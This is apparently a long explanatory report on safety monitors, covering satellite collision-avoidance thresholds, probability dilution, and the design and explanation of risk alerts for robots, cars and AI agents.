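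From December 2025 to May 2026, SpaceX's first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres, an annual rate of about 36 per satellite, and its second-generation satellites made 142,015, or about 46 per satellite per year. Together, the two generations averaged about 1,140 manoeuvres a day. OneWeb's roughly 640 satellites make about 150 a month, or just under three per satellite per year. The difference can't be attributed to the thresholds alone, because OneWeb's satellites fly much higher, at about 1,200 km, where there is less traffic.

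Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) analysed 76,225 NASA records of close approaches in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*. With radii matched to each mission, 318 had a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 and 7,045 had one above 1 in 10 million. Making the threshold 1,000 times stricter therefore flagged about 22 times as many events. Each extra manoeuvre uses fuel and interrupts the satellite's work. It also changes the satellite's path, which creates new close approaches to check.

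Most of the work comes before any manoeuvre. OneWeb receives about 100,000 conjunction messages a day, many of them updates on the same events. Reading one day's messages at a minute each would take about 1,670 hours. *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, by Ravi, Frueh and colleagues, reports that the five organisations surveyed had between two and seven analysts each.

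OneWeb's software therefore groups the messages by event, selects the most trustworthy one and recomputes the probability. If the event meets one of the rules, typically within 48 hours of closest approach, the software plans several manoeuvres and has them checked for new conjunctions before choosing one. It also tracks agreements with other operators about which satellite should move, since two satellites that both manoeuvre could move into each other's path. SpaceX has similar agreements with some operators whose satellites pass through its orbits. Under these agreements, the other operator is responsible for acting early, and SpaceX can still act later if the risk remains.

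### The risk a fleet accepts

Close approaches below the threshold still carry some risk, and a large fleet has many of them. Minguijon Pallas and colleagues call the risk that remains at the decision point "accepted risk". They took the last probability available before each of OneWeb's close approaches and combined these probabilities with the compounding formula. From July 2024 to June 2025, the accepted risk for the whole fleet was 1.27%, more than 600 times the 2 in 100,000 threshold at which OneWeb would move a single satellite.

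They warn against reading the 1.27% as a forecast of collisions, because the events may not be independent and the individual probabilities aren't calibrated. The calculation also assumes each satellite has about three times its real radius, as a safety margin. The probability grows with the square of the combined radius, so this margin can inflate it by up to a factor of nine, and correcting the size alone could lower the total to as little as 0.14%. They use the figure to follow trends within their own fleet. A few of the worst events often made up most of a day's risk. Late "pop-up" events, which became dangerous less than 12 hours before closest approach, contributed about 5% to 50% of a month's total, so faster warnings might be worth paying for.

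Lewis and Skelton conclude that some constellations face a collision risk of more than 10% a year even after manoeuvres. Their estimate uses public orbit data and, for each event, the highest probability that any level of tracking uncertainty could produce. It also assumes that manoeuvres reduce the average probability by a factor of about three. The 10% figure is a reason to measure the risk that operators accept, but it shouldn't be treated as that measurement, because using the highest probability for each event overstates the risk.

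### How poor tracking lowers the probability

The second column of the table uses the formula above to show how the computed probability changes with tracking uncertainty for two objects with a combined radius of 10 m and an estimated miss distance of 500 m. If the objects are instead on course for a head-on collision, tracking errors can push the computed probability below 1 in 10,000, and an operator using that customary threshold would do nothing. The third column shows how often this would happen.

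| Tracking uncertainty (S) | Computed probability at an estimated miss of 500 m | Head-on collisions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 0.0002 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 200 m | 0.5 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 350 m | 1.5 in 10,000 | 25% |
| 500 m | 1.2 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 m | 0.4 in 10,000 | 100% |
| 5,000 m | 0.02 in 10,000 | 100% |

With good tracking, the probability is tiny because the objects are almost certainly 500 m apart. As tracking gets worse, a collision becomes more plausible and the probability rises. Once the position uncertainty exceeds about 350 m, the probability falls, because the possible positions are spread so widely that hardly any of them would have the objects touching. Engineers call this probability dilution. An operator who lost good tracking data could see the alert disappear even though the objects' orbits had not changed.

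The formula gives its highest probability, R²/2S², when the estimated miss is zero, and the third column follows from this maximum. In a head-on collision, the share missed is the threshold divided by the maximum. When the uncertainty is 100 m, the maximum is 0.5%, so a threshold of 0.01% misses 2%. Carpenter and colleagues got the same 2% from 10,000 simulated predictions. Once the uncertainty exceeds about 700 m, the maximum is below the threshold, and no measurement can trigger a manoeuvre.

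### False confidence and the replies to it

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is a symptom of a deeper problem, which they call false confidence. A probability calculation must divide 100% between "collision" and "no collision", so when poor data give little probability to a collision, the rest goes to "no collision". If the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, the analyst will always compute at least a 99.5% chance of safety, even if the objects are about to collide.

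Their theorem shows that any ordinary probability distribution for a fixed but unknown quantity has this flaw for some statements. The proof uses a very small region around the true value. The statement "the true value is outside this region" is false, but it almost always gets a high probability because the region is so small. The values that would mean a collision form a small region of this kind. Balch and colleagues propose manoeuvring whenever the two objects' uncertainty regions overlap. With regions four standard deviations wide, the collision rate would be at most 0.227% per conjunction, however poor the tracking, provided the stated uncertainties are correct.

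In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) accept that the standard calculation misleads, but think the problem can be avoided with a different kind of distribution, built from how often the measurement method would be wrong if repeated. In their example, objects collide if they come within 2 units of each other, the measured distance is 5, and the standard deviation is 2.5. The standard calculation gives a collision probability just under 5%, while theirs gives 22% confidence in a collision. When the true distance is just under 2 units, their method reports more than 95% confidence in safety only about 5% of the time. The theorem still applies to their distribution for some statements, but they claim protection only for statements about intervals, such as "the distance is between 0 and 2".

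*Space Oddity?* (2021) proposed another reply, which is to replace the probability with a test. The operator assumes that the miss distance is dangerously small and dismisses the event only if the data contradict this. Poor tracking data rarely can, so the alert stays on. The drawback is that the test raises many more alerts. On the NASA records, Elkantassi and colleagues' version flagged 11,576 events at a level of 1 in 10,000, compared with 315 for the collision probability. At a level of 10%, it still flagged 5,246 events but missed 79 of the 315 that the collision probability had flagged. The records contain no collisions, so they can't show which method was right. Carpenter and colleagues compared the two methods on 19,317 artificial collisions and as many near misses, and the test was better at telling collisions from near misses. Operators would also have to learn how to interpret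 the test result. A result of 30% means that the data can't rule out a collision, and Carpenter and colleagues warn against reading it as a 30% chance of one.

The disagreement is partly about which error to control. If the other object was equally likely to pass anywhere nearby before anyone tracked it, the diluted probabilities in the table can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that about two in a million approaches with the 5,000 m reading would end in a collision. All of those collisions would still fall below the threshold. Carpenter and colleagues find that assuming equal likelihood usually introduces only a small error. A low diluted probability can therefore be correct, but it gives the operator no reason to stop watching, because the next measurement could raise it a hundredfold.

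Cunen and colleagues point out that skilled assessors already use a high probability to identify dangerous events but don't treat a low one as proof of safety. Some operators compute the highest probability that any level of uncertainty would give, which in the example is 1.5 in 10,000. A much lower threshold also helps. In the example, an operator using SpaceX's threshold would miss only 0.6% of head-on collisions at an uncertainty of 1,000 m and 15% at 5,000 m, while one using the customary threshold would miss them all. That seems a substantial gain for an operator able to make the extra manoeuvres, although Balch and colleagues call lowering the threshold unproductive because the share of collisions missed still depends on the tracking.

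### One in five or one in fifty

*Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites* (Silverstein, 2023) describes a close approach in April 2021 between a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket body, neither of which could manoeuvre. The European Union's tracking service put the probability of a collision at one in five, while other analysts put it at one in fifty. The objects passed safely, but this is weak evidence for either estimate, since a safe pass was likely under both (80% and 98%). The disagreement wouldn't have changed the decision for a working satellite, because even one in fifty is 200 times the customary threshold of 1 in 10,000. A tenfold disagreement would have changed the decision if the estimates had been 3 in 100,000 and 3 in 10,000, because only the second is above the threshold.

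Silverstein explains that analysts use different observations and models, often proprietary, so operators may be unable to find out why two estimates differ. Alfano and colleagues list six sources of error that can each change the probability by several orders of magnitude, including unannounced manoeuvres, wrong position uncertainties and wrong object sizes. The shape used to represent an object also affects the estimate. One of two dead satellites that passed within about 20 m of each other in January 2020 had a long boom, so a sphere big enough to contain the satellite was mostly empty space. Replacing such spheres with boxes typically cuts the estimated probability by a factor of three or more. SpaceX complains that some operators publish overly optimistic uncertainties and others publish physically implausible paths.

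It is hard to tell how well calibrated these probabilities are. The average probability in Elkantassi and colleagues' records implies about 1.4 collisions in total. None occurred, but there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of that even if every probability were right, and some of the satellites may have manoeuvred.

Analysts also disagree when they have the same data. Ravi and colleagues gave six analysts the same 30 events, most of them chosen because they were near the threshold or showed unusual trends. One analyst would have manoeuvred 17 times and another only once. Pairs of analysts agreed on between 37% and 87% of events, and the pair at 87% agreed mostly because both almost always decided against manoeuvring. The analyst who would have manoeuvred only once used a threshold of 1 in 1,000. The others also considered trends, but in different ways. One would manoeuvre if the probability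 suddenly jumped, even below the threshold, while another would wait if the trends in the miss distance were inconsistent. Some treated a diluted probability as a warning that it might rise, while another declined to act on highly diluted events because the large uncertainty makes the manoeuvre expensive.

The events had no known outcomes, so the study can't be used to judge who decided best. It does show that the same probability can lead to different decisions, though routine cases would have produced more agreement. Four of the five organisations wanted automation as soon as possible, but some analysts expected people to keep supervising because a mistake could be so serious.

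### What carries over to cars, robots and AI agents

Orbits follow known physics, so operators can compute a collision probability for two objects that have never come near each other. No equation predicts whether a robot will return to the stove, so its monitor has to learn from recorded runs. Analysts' collision estimates can differ tenfold even for two dead objects in orbit. A robot's owner should expect a learned estimate to be at least as uncertain, which makes its second decimal place doubtful.

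Satellite operators have hours or days to decide and can ask for more tracking first, unlike a driver who has a third of a second to react. The situation of an AI agent about to send an email is closer to the satellite operator's, because software can hold the email while someone checks it.

A satellite's standard response is a manoeuvre whose effect is easy to calculate in advance. OneWeb's software calculates the collision probability that would remain after each candidate manoeuvre before it picks one. For a household robot, the risk after an intervention has to be estimated from trials.

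Dilution can affect any monitor whose danger zone is small compared with its uncertainty. Suppose a robot arm's camera fails, and the monitor then calculates risk as if a worker were equally likely to be anywhere in a hall of 100 square metres. If the arm can reach 2 square metres, the monitor shows a 2% risk even when the worker is standing next to it, which is too low to trigger an alarm set at 5%. A separate rule could stop the arm when the worker's position is too uncertain, just as OneWeb's distance rules can trigger a manoeuvre when the collision probability is low.

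Of the problems with using a collision probability threshold, accepted risk applies most directly to other autonomous systems. If a company has 10,000 robots that each make ten trips a day, and each trip has a 1 in 10,000 risk of a safety violation, no single trip seems worth an alert, but the company should still expect about ten violations a day.

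## Choosing alert levels, numbers and words

Once a monitor has an estimate and a threshold, its designer must decide how to present the risk to the operator. A 14% probability of a violation can appear as a yellow light, a percentage, the word "possible" or a vibration in the seat. Experiments on alarms, weather forecasts and automated driving give some guidance on which form to choose.

### How many levels

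The simplest display has two levels, alarm and silence. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a likelihood alarm display, which has extra levels to show how probable the event is. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers contained a signal, and a simulated monitor indicated the likelihood of a signal by colour or synthetic speech. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their load.

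*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarm displays with two, three and four levels. In the experiment, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did subtractions to order supplies while deciding whether to repair containers that the alarm system flagged. They had five seconds for each decision and no information except the alert. Out of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All three systems used equally good detectors and the same lowest threshold, so each flagged 68 containers, and only the grading of the alerts differed. After a practice round, the experimenters told the students how often each kind of alert was right.

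| Display | Alert | Alert precision | Alerts | Answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels | red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three levels | red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four levels | red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Wrong decisions fell with each added level, mainly because the students made fewer needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in misses, which matter more for safety. Misses may still have fallen slightly, but groups of about 15 people may have been too small to show it. Within a level, the students could only guess which alerts were real, so their response rates imply about 14 missed faults with two levels, 12 or 13 with three, and 10 with four.

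Wiczorek and colleagues also offer another explanation for the success of the four-level display. The students answered most red and amber alerts and ignored nearly all the yellow ones, so they may have treated the four levels as two. In that case, a two-level alarm with a higher threshold would have worked just as well. A follow-up experiment with 60 students tested this by adding a two-level alarm that used only the middle threshold, which gave it a precision of 69%. Its detector missed more faults than the others did, but the students who had this alarm still missed fewer faults than any other group because they answered the alarms they got.

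Under the payment scheme, students lost two points for either a miss or a needless repair, so a repair was worthwhile only if a fault was at least as likely as not. A student who followed this rule perfectly would have made about 18 wrong decisions with either three or four levels, so the fourth level gave students nothing new to act on. By the same calculation as for the misses, the actual students made about 23 wrong decisions with three levels and 19 with four. The fourth level seems to have helped by making the yellow alerts so unconvincing that students stopped guessing. With two levels, they made about 36 wrong decisions, more than the 30 they would have made by ignoring the alarm completely.

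About six of the 34 yellow alerts in the experiment (18%) were real. Ignoring them was sensible because a miss was no worse than a false alarm. With the household robot's 10% threshold, alerts with 18% precision would all be worth answering. The students might have answered more yellow alerts if misses had been worse, but a designer shouldn't count on it. It seems safer to give each level its own response. If the operator can only call the robot back or leave it alone, two levels are enough. A third makes sense if the operator can do something else, such as check the kitchen camera.

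### Why student pilots gained nothing from a third level

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit of three alert levels over two. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. The three-level alert added an amber border, or the spoken words "traffic traffic", for close calls.

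The extra level even made performance worse in some ways. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels. In the second, the pilots responded more slowly to three-level visual alerts when tracking was difficult. By Wickens and Colcombe's account, Sorkin and colleagues found the opposite, that a graded alarm helped most when tracking was hard.

Several differences could explain why the students gained and the pilots didn't. The pilots could see the aircraft, while the students had only the alert. The pilots' two-level alerts were right more than 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the students', so the pilots had fewer false alarms to sort out. Conflicts made up about half of the events. The pilots' middle level marked the cases hardest to judge, about half of which were real conflicts. An amber border therefore gave them a reason to look more closely, which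 took attention away from flying, whereas the students could ignore a yellow alert. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

Access to other information is a plausible explanation, because graded alerts have also failed to help in other tasks where people could judge for themselves. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, describes three experiments in which people looked for a signal with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They did about equally well with yes-or-no advice and with graded judgements. In both cases they did much worse than they could have by properly combining the advice with what they saw. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tried to help people use the aid better by changing the format of its cues, without success. Extra levels therefore look more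 promising for the user on the phone, who can't see the stove, than for a driver who is watching the road.

### What people understand by "likely"

The students' four-level display also labelled yellow "potentially too high", amber "probably too high" and red "too high". The precisions of these levels were 18%, 50% and 88%, respectively. The students knew those percentages, but an operator who sees only the words has to guess them. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, cites research in which readers took "likely" to mean anything from about 50% to 100%, and "possible" anything from 0% to 100%.

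According to *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019), readers disagree most about phrases for probabilities between 20% and 80%. They also interpret opposite phrases asymmetrically. In one study, readers put "quite likely" at 79% on average, but a designer can't assume that they would put "quite unlikely" at 21%. Changing "quite likely to stay safe" to "quite unlikely to break the rule" may therefore change the probability an operator infers. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) describes research on talking robots by Bartneck and Moltchanova, who found that phrases such as "almost certainly" corresponded only imperfectly to numbers.

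A legend that defines each probability word can help operators translate it into the intended number, but they may still decide differently than if they had seen the number itself. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people made decisions after receiving a probability in words or in figures. At medium and high likelihoods, the two formats led to different decisions, even among people who had translated the words into the intended number.

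Some people find words easier and more personal than numbers, and in one sample that Grounds cites, 30% preferred them. Words also signal that an estimate is imprecise, which is fair for a 14% estimate learned from 30 runs. But a range such as "5% to 30%" also shows the imprecision, and is less open to interpretation.

### Percentages, frequencies and the chance of rain

A precise percentage can still be ambiguous. When people hear that there is a 30% chance of rain, some think it will rain for 30% of the time, others think it will rain over 30% of the area, and others think, as forecasters intend, that it rains on 30% of days like this one. Grounds takes the example from Gigerenzer and Edwards, who blame the missing reference class, the set of cases that the percentage refers to.

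"Risk: 14%" is even easier to misread. The user on the phone could take it to mean that 14% of such robots are unsafe, or that the robot has used up 14% of its ten minutes. The alert needs to name the event and the time horizon, and make clear that 14% refers to situations like the present one.

Natural frequencies, such as "14 out of 100 trips like this", include the reference class. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found that both patients and doctors understood medical risks better in this form than as percentages. But Grounds points out that much of the research favouring frequencies asked people to compare risks. When people made a decision from a single estimate, frequencies and percentages worked equally well. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites an experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency.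 An operator deciding whether to answer one alert is closer to the single-estimate case, so a percentage is a reasonable choice if the sentence around it gives the reference class. A percentage is also shorter and easier to compare with a threshold.

Very small probabilities are a problem in either format, because people sometimes treat a risk near zero as no risk at all. LeClerc (2014) notes in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they read about a single gamble, but that the perceived likelihood drops when they live through repeated cases. An operator reads the number on the screen but also remembers earlier alerts after which nothing happened, and over time those memories may well affect the operator's judgment more than the number does.

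This matters for thresholds as low as the 0.625% in the earlier cost example, because an operator who sees "0.7% risk" may carry on with a phone call even though the risk is above the threshold. Showing more decimal places won't help. Satellite operators act on far smaller probabilities, such as 1 in 10,000, but they have written rules for when to manoeuvre, so they don't need to feel alarmed before they act. A household alert could similarly recommend an action as well as show the risk.

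### A probability, advice, or both

Susan Joslyn and her colleagues at the University of Washington have tested this combination with a task about icy roads, described in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015). In each of many trials, participants see a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decide whether to pay for salting a town's roads. If they don't pay and the roads freeze, they incur a large penalty. The costs make salting worthwhile even when frost is fairly unlikely, and the most common mistake is not salting when they should.

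According to Grounds's summary of the results, people who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than people who saw only the temperature. Advice on whether to salt made no difference on its own, but when it came with the probability, people made better decisions and gambled less. Showing the probability helped more when the temperature forecasts were less accurate, which is encouraging for monitors that have to predict far ahead.

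Advice alone may fail partly because the low threshold makes it look wrong on the many nights when the roads don't freeze, though the experiments don't establish the reason. Someone who saw the probability beforehand has less reason to feel misled.

LeClerc suggests another reason why people gamble. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% preferred the certain option. When the same choice was described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance of no deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. An operator responding to an alert also chooses between losses, either a small, certain interruption or a larger, uncertain harm. The alert's wording could therefore encourage operators to risk the harm, especially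 if it emphasises the interruption.

People don't seem to need to be good at maths to use numerical probabilities. In three experiments, Grounds found that people with better number skills made better decisions from numerical forecasts, but no group did substantially worse with the numbers than without them. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a systematic review, concludes that average people can use probabilities if they are presented well, and that probabilities generally improve decisions.

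This is the best evidence for putting a percentage in an alert, but it comes from weather forecasting, where the probabilities are often well calibrated and people may have hours to decide. Designers can't expect the same results from a monitor that is badly calibrated or that gives a driver only a second to read the alert.

### Showing doubt about the estimate

Showing a range may reduce trust only a little, even if designers worry that it will make the monitor look incompetent. *Forecasting* (2020), a review, cites experiments in which people noticed when a report expressed more uncertainty but trusted the report and its source only slightly less. It also notes that experts have similar concerns and hesitate to publish uncertainty because it invites criticism and misreading.

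Attention is the bigger constraint. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) warns that extra uncertainty information can increase workload, and cites interviews in which drivers were sharply divided over whether they wanted it. A range is most useful when it could change what the operator does. Under the cost rule, "14%, possibly 5% to 30%" calls for the same response as a plain 14%, unless the operator can easily find out more. The range might prompt the user on the phone to check the kitchen camera, but a driver with two seconds left could do nothing with it. For most alerts, the range should probably appear only when the operator taps to see it.

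### Dials, lights, sounds and vibrating seats

A number on a screen helps only someone who looks at it. In *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) compared two ways of showing an automated car's uncertainty, each with four levels. One was an animated heartbeat on the dashboard with a number that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute. The other combined a light strip with vibration in the seat. The 24 participants used both displays in a driving simulator while doing a visual search task on a tablet as the car drove through varying fog. Each drive ended with a request to take over, seven seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle.

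| Measure | Dashboard number | Light and vibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to look at the road after uncertainty rose | 7.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Share of gaze on the road at the highest level | 32% | 45% |
| Share of gaze on the display at the highest level | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Smallest time to collision during the takeover | 2.5 s | 3.5 s |

Participants also reported less mental demand and effort with the light and vibration, and 20 of the 24 preferred them. Participants took over about 0.7 seconds sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. One participant said they had to keep checking the number for fear of missing a change.

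The light strip sat above the tablet, where people were already looking, while the number was on the dashboard. The light strip also used simple signals instead of digits and was paired with seat vibration, so the comparison doesn't show which feature made the difference. Kunze acknowledges that the dashboard display could have used simpler signals too, and a number beside the tablet might have done much better. The experiment supports using light and vibration to get the operator's attention, but neither display showed a violation probability, so it can't show how well light or vibration would convey 14%.

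Sound can do that job too, but its drawbacks depend on how often it goes off. In the first of two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, pilots detected conflicts more accurately with spoken alerts than with a coloured border, and their tracking didn't suffer. In the second, the detector had a lower threshold and gave more false alarms. The advantage in accuracy almost disappeared, and tracking seemed to get slightly worse with sound. Spoken alerts are therefore best kept for warnings that are rare and usually worth the interruption.

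### One alert, rewritten

Suppose the user is on the phone and the robot is on the porch. A poor alert might read:

> Caution: robot possibly unsafe. Confidence 86%.

A better one would be a short vibration of the phone, followed by this text:

> **Call the robot back to the kitchen now.** There is a 14% risk that it will leave the lit stove for more than 10 minutes on this trip. This happens on about 14 in 100 trips like this one. Calling now lowers the risk to 3%. Calling will work for the next 6 minutes.

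The 3% and the six minutes are invented.

The revised message puts the action first because the user has a call to get back to. It keeps the risk beside the action because the road-salt experiments found no benefit from advice alone. It omits "possibly", which readers can take to mean almost any probability, and replaces "unsafe" with a specific event and a time frame, "on this trip", so readers know what the percentage refers to. The "14 in 100 trips" line repeats the number for readers who find frequencies easier. The evidence for including it is mixed, so it should be cut first if space is short.

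The alert shows a 14% risk instead of 86% confidence because the user has to decide what to do about a possible violation and may relax on seeing a high confidence figure. The disease experiment supports this only indirectly, since it changed how the outcomes were described and not the probability. The alert's last line adds what a call would achieve and how long the user has to make it.

The alert has no yellow or amber version because the user has only one action to choose. The vibration gets their attention without interrupting the phone call, although Kunze tested vibration in a car seat and only together with a light. The range of 5% to 30% appears after a tap, next to the link to the kitchen camera, where a user who doubts the 14% can check the stove.

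## Explaining why an alert was raised

The rewritten stove alert gives the user an action, a risk and a deadline, but no reason. A user about to hang up on a caller may well want one. An operator may need up to five pieces of information: which rule might be violated, what is raising the risk, what would lower it, how much time is left, and how much to trust the estimate. How a monitor computes the risk determines which of these it can supply.

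### What different monitors can supply

| The operator needs to know | Markov chain | Bow-tie diagram | Learned score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which rule is at stake | the rule that defines the unsafe state | the accident at the right of the diagram | the kind of failure, if the training data labelled it |
| What raises the risk | the current state and the dangerous transition | the threat and the weakened barrier | nothing, without an added attribution method |
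| What would lower it | a recalculation with one transition changed | a recalculation with a barrier restored | a new score for changed inputs, which may mislead |
| How much time is left | a countdown, if the states include one | only the risk over a chosen horizon | only if the predictor covers several horizons |
| How far to trust the estimate | the number of recorded runs | the data behind each barrier's failure rate | its calibration in similar conditions |

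Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built an alert for their household robot that covers the top two rows. It has one field each for the rule, the current state, and the dangerous transition with its probability. The language model that controls the robot reads the alert and might respond by turning off the stove before leaving. The alert doesn't include the time left or the fact that the estimate comes from only 30 runs.

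A person reading those fields could easily confuse two percentages. In the stove example worked by hand, a robot in the kitchen has a 3% chance of leaving at the next step and a 5.8% chance of eventually breaking the rule. Replacing the 3% with the phrase "about to leave the kitchen" would be clearer.

A Markov chain can also show what would lower the risk. In the same example, either halving the robot's chance of leaving at each step or doubling its chance of turning off the stove would cut the risk from 5.8% to 3.0%. A designer could run such calculations in advance and include the most effective change in the alert.

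When the risk estimate comes from a bow-tie diagram, the reason for an alert is usually an unreliable barrier. For Hartsell and colleagues' simulated car, an alert could read "emergency brakes unreliable in this rain", and a driver would know to slow down.

A learned score comes with no reasons, so designers add an attribution method, which divides the score among the inputs. A popular one, SHAP, gives each input its average effect when added to every combination of the others. Suppose a predictor's score is 5% in clear weather with a clean camera, 10% in rain, 15% with a dirty camera, and 40% with both. Rain adds 5 points when the camera is clean and 25 when it is dirty, so SHAP credits it with 15. The dirty camera gets 20, and the two shares add up to the 35-point increase. But an operator who sees "rain: 15 points" may expect the risk to fall by 15 points when the rain stops, although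 the predictor's score would fall by 25.

The designer also has to check that an attribution is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the predictor uses. A common test is to blank out the parts of the image that the method ranks highest and see whether the score changes more than when random parts of the same size are blanked out. The test isn't perfect, because a predictor may react oddly to any image with holes in it. Some such check is still necessary, because Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite evidence that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model's output in the same case. They also note that researchers rarely test explanation methods on the people meant to use them.

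### Causes and clues

Even a perfectly faithful attribution explains only the score, and the input that drives the score may not be what makes a violation likely. Suppose a robot breaks the stove rule on 20% of trips when the hall light is on and 5% when it is off, because the light is usually on in the evening, when parcels arrive. The light helps the monitor predict violations, but switching it off would not make a violation less likely. If someone switched the light on and off at random, the two rates would be about the same.

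ProbGuard's left-turn scenario raises the same problem. The estimated collision risk of a slow-moving car rises from 47.15% to 56.78% when a vehicle with priority is ahead. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues attribute the increase to unsafe yielding and the 47% baseline to the difficulty of the turn. An alert that gave the priority vehicle as the reason would leave most of the risk unexplained, because that vehicle adds fewer than 10 of the 57 percentage points.

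Even those points may not be due to the vehicle. Priority vehicles could be more common in heavy traffic, or when the car is already far into the junction, and either condition could raise the risk by itself. Waiting for the vehicle to pass would then reduce the risk by less than the difference between the two figures. The figures come from different recorded moments, whereas a fair test would compare the same moment with and without the vehicle. This can be done in a simulator by restoring the moment, removing the vehicle and rerunning the turn many times. Without such a test, "risk is higher in situations like this" is a safer wording than "risk is high because of the vehicle ahead".

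This matters less if the operator can only stop the system or leave it alone, because a clue that predicts the violation is enough to make that choice. An operator who wants to fix the problem needs to know the cause.

### Explanations and wrong advice

The evidence is mostly discouraging for designers, who often hope that giving reasons will help people notice when a system is wrong. Most of it comes from experiments in which an AI gives advice and a person makes the decision.

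According to *First Impressions* (2026), an early experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in 2020 showed that a confidence score can help people adjust their trust in a model. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people's decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The same review describes another experiment in which explanations made people accept more advice but didn't improve their results beyond what confidence scores alone achieved.

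Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people became no better at rejecting wrong advice. At that accuracy, this works out to three or four more correct decisions per hundred cars. The gain comes from people following a mostly reliable AI more often, so it would shrink if the AI were less reliable.

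Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photos and on its specifications. Seeing the two agree made people follow the advice more, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. Seeing them disagree had no effect. Trusting agreement is reasonable, since two sources that agree are usually better evidence. But a designer should be careful with a line such as "camera and radar both confirm the danger" unless tests show that alerts supported by both sensors are right more often.

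Other experiments suggest that explanations can increase confidence more than accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), about 27 people (judging by the reported statistics) first worked alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but didn't make them more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

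The effect of an explanation also depends on its format and audience. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. With text explanations, people with no experience of AI switched 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. The experienced group switched most often when shown bar charts, at 59.0%. A designer who tests explanations only on colleagues could therefore choose the wrong one for the public.

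Explanations may fail partly because people read them instead of checking the facts. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' eyes as they reviewed an AI's changes to a shift plan. When explanations were shown, participants spent more time looking at them and less at the plan, and they accepted about as many changes as before. Similarly, an operator might read an explanation about the stove instead of checking the camera picture, which is one tap away.

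Explaining the AI's uncertainty doesn't seem to help much either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict, and no explanation, with about 208 participants. People were less confident in their decisions when the AI was uncertain, but their confidence fell by almost the same amount with an explanation of the uncertainty (5.87 to 5.68 on a seven-point scale) as with no explanation (5.88 to 5.68). The AI's stated certainty was apparently enough for them to adjust their confidence.

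*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. When people answered questions together with AI partners, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This fits a suggestion that Mishra and colleagues take from earlier research, that what matters is whether people can verify a claim for themselves. An operator could verify an alert that said "The stove is on and the robot is on the porch", but not one that said only "Risk factors: location, appliance state".

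These findings don't apply directly to alerts. In the experiments, advice was wrong if it recommended an incorrect answer. An alert that gives a 14% probability of a violation isn't wrong just because no violation follows, and if the alert threshold is well chosen, the operator should still respond. If operators are ignoring alerts they should respond to, an explanation that makes them agree more often could help. It becomes dangerous when the estimate is wrong, especially when it is too low, because a fluent explanation of why everything is fine would discourage the operator from checking.

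### Showing drivers what the car has noticed

An explanation attached to an alert can't help when there is no alert. Researchers on automated driving use the term "silent failure" for when a car fails to detect a hazard and keeps driving. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays that run all the time, so that a driver might spot the car's mistake.

In a simulator study, 48 drivers each met six silent failures, which came without a warning from the car. The drivers were split into four groups that saw different images projected onto the view ahead. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Another saw the path the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds, which could run straight through the hazard. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

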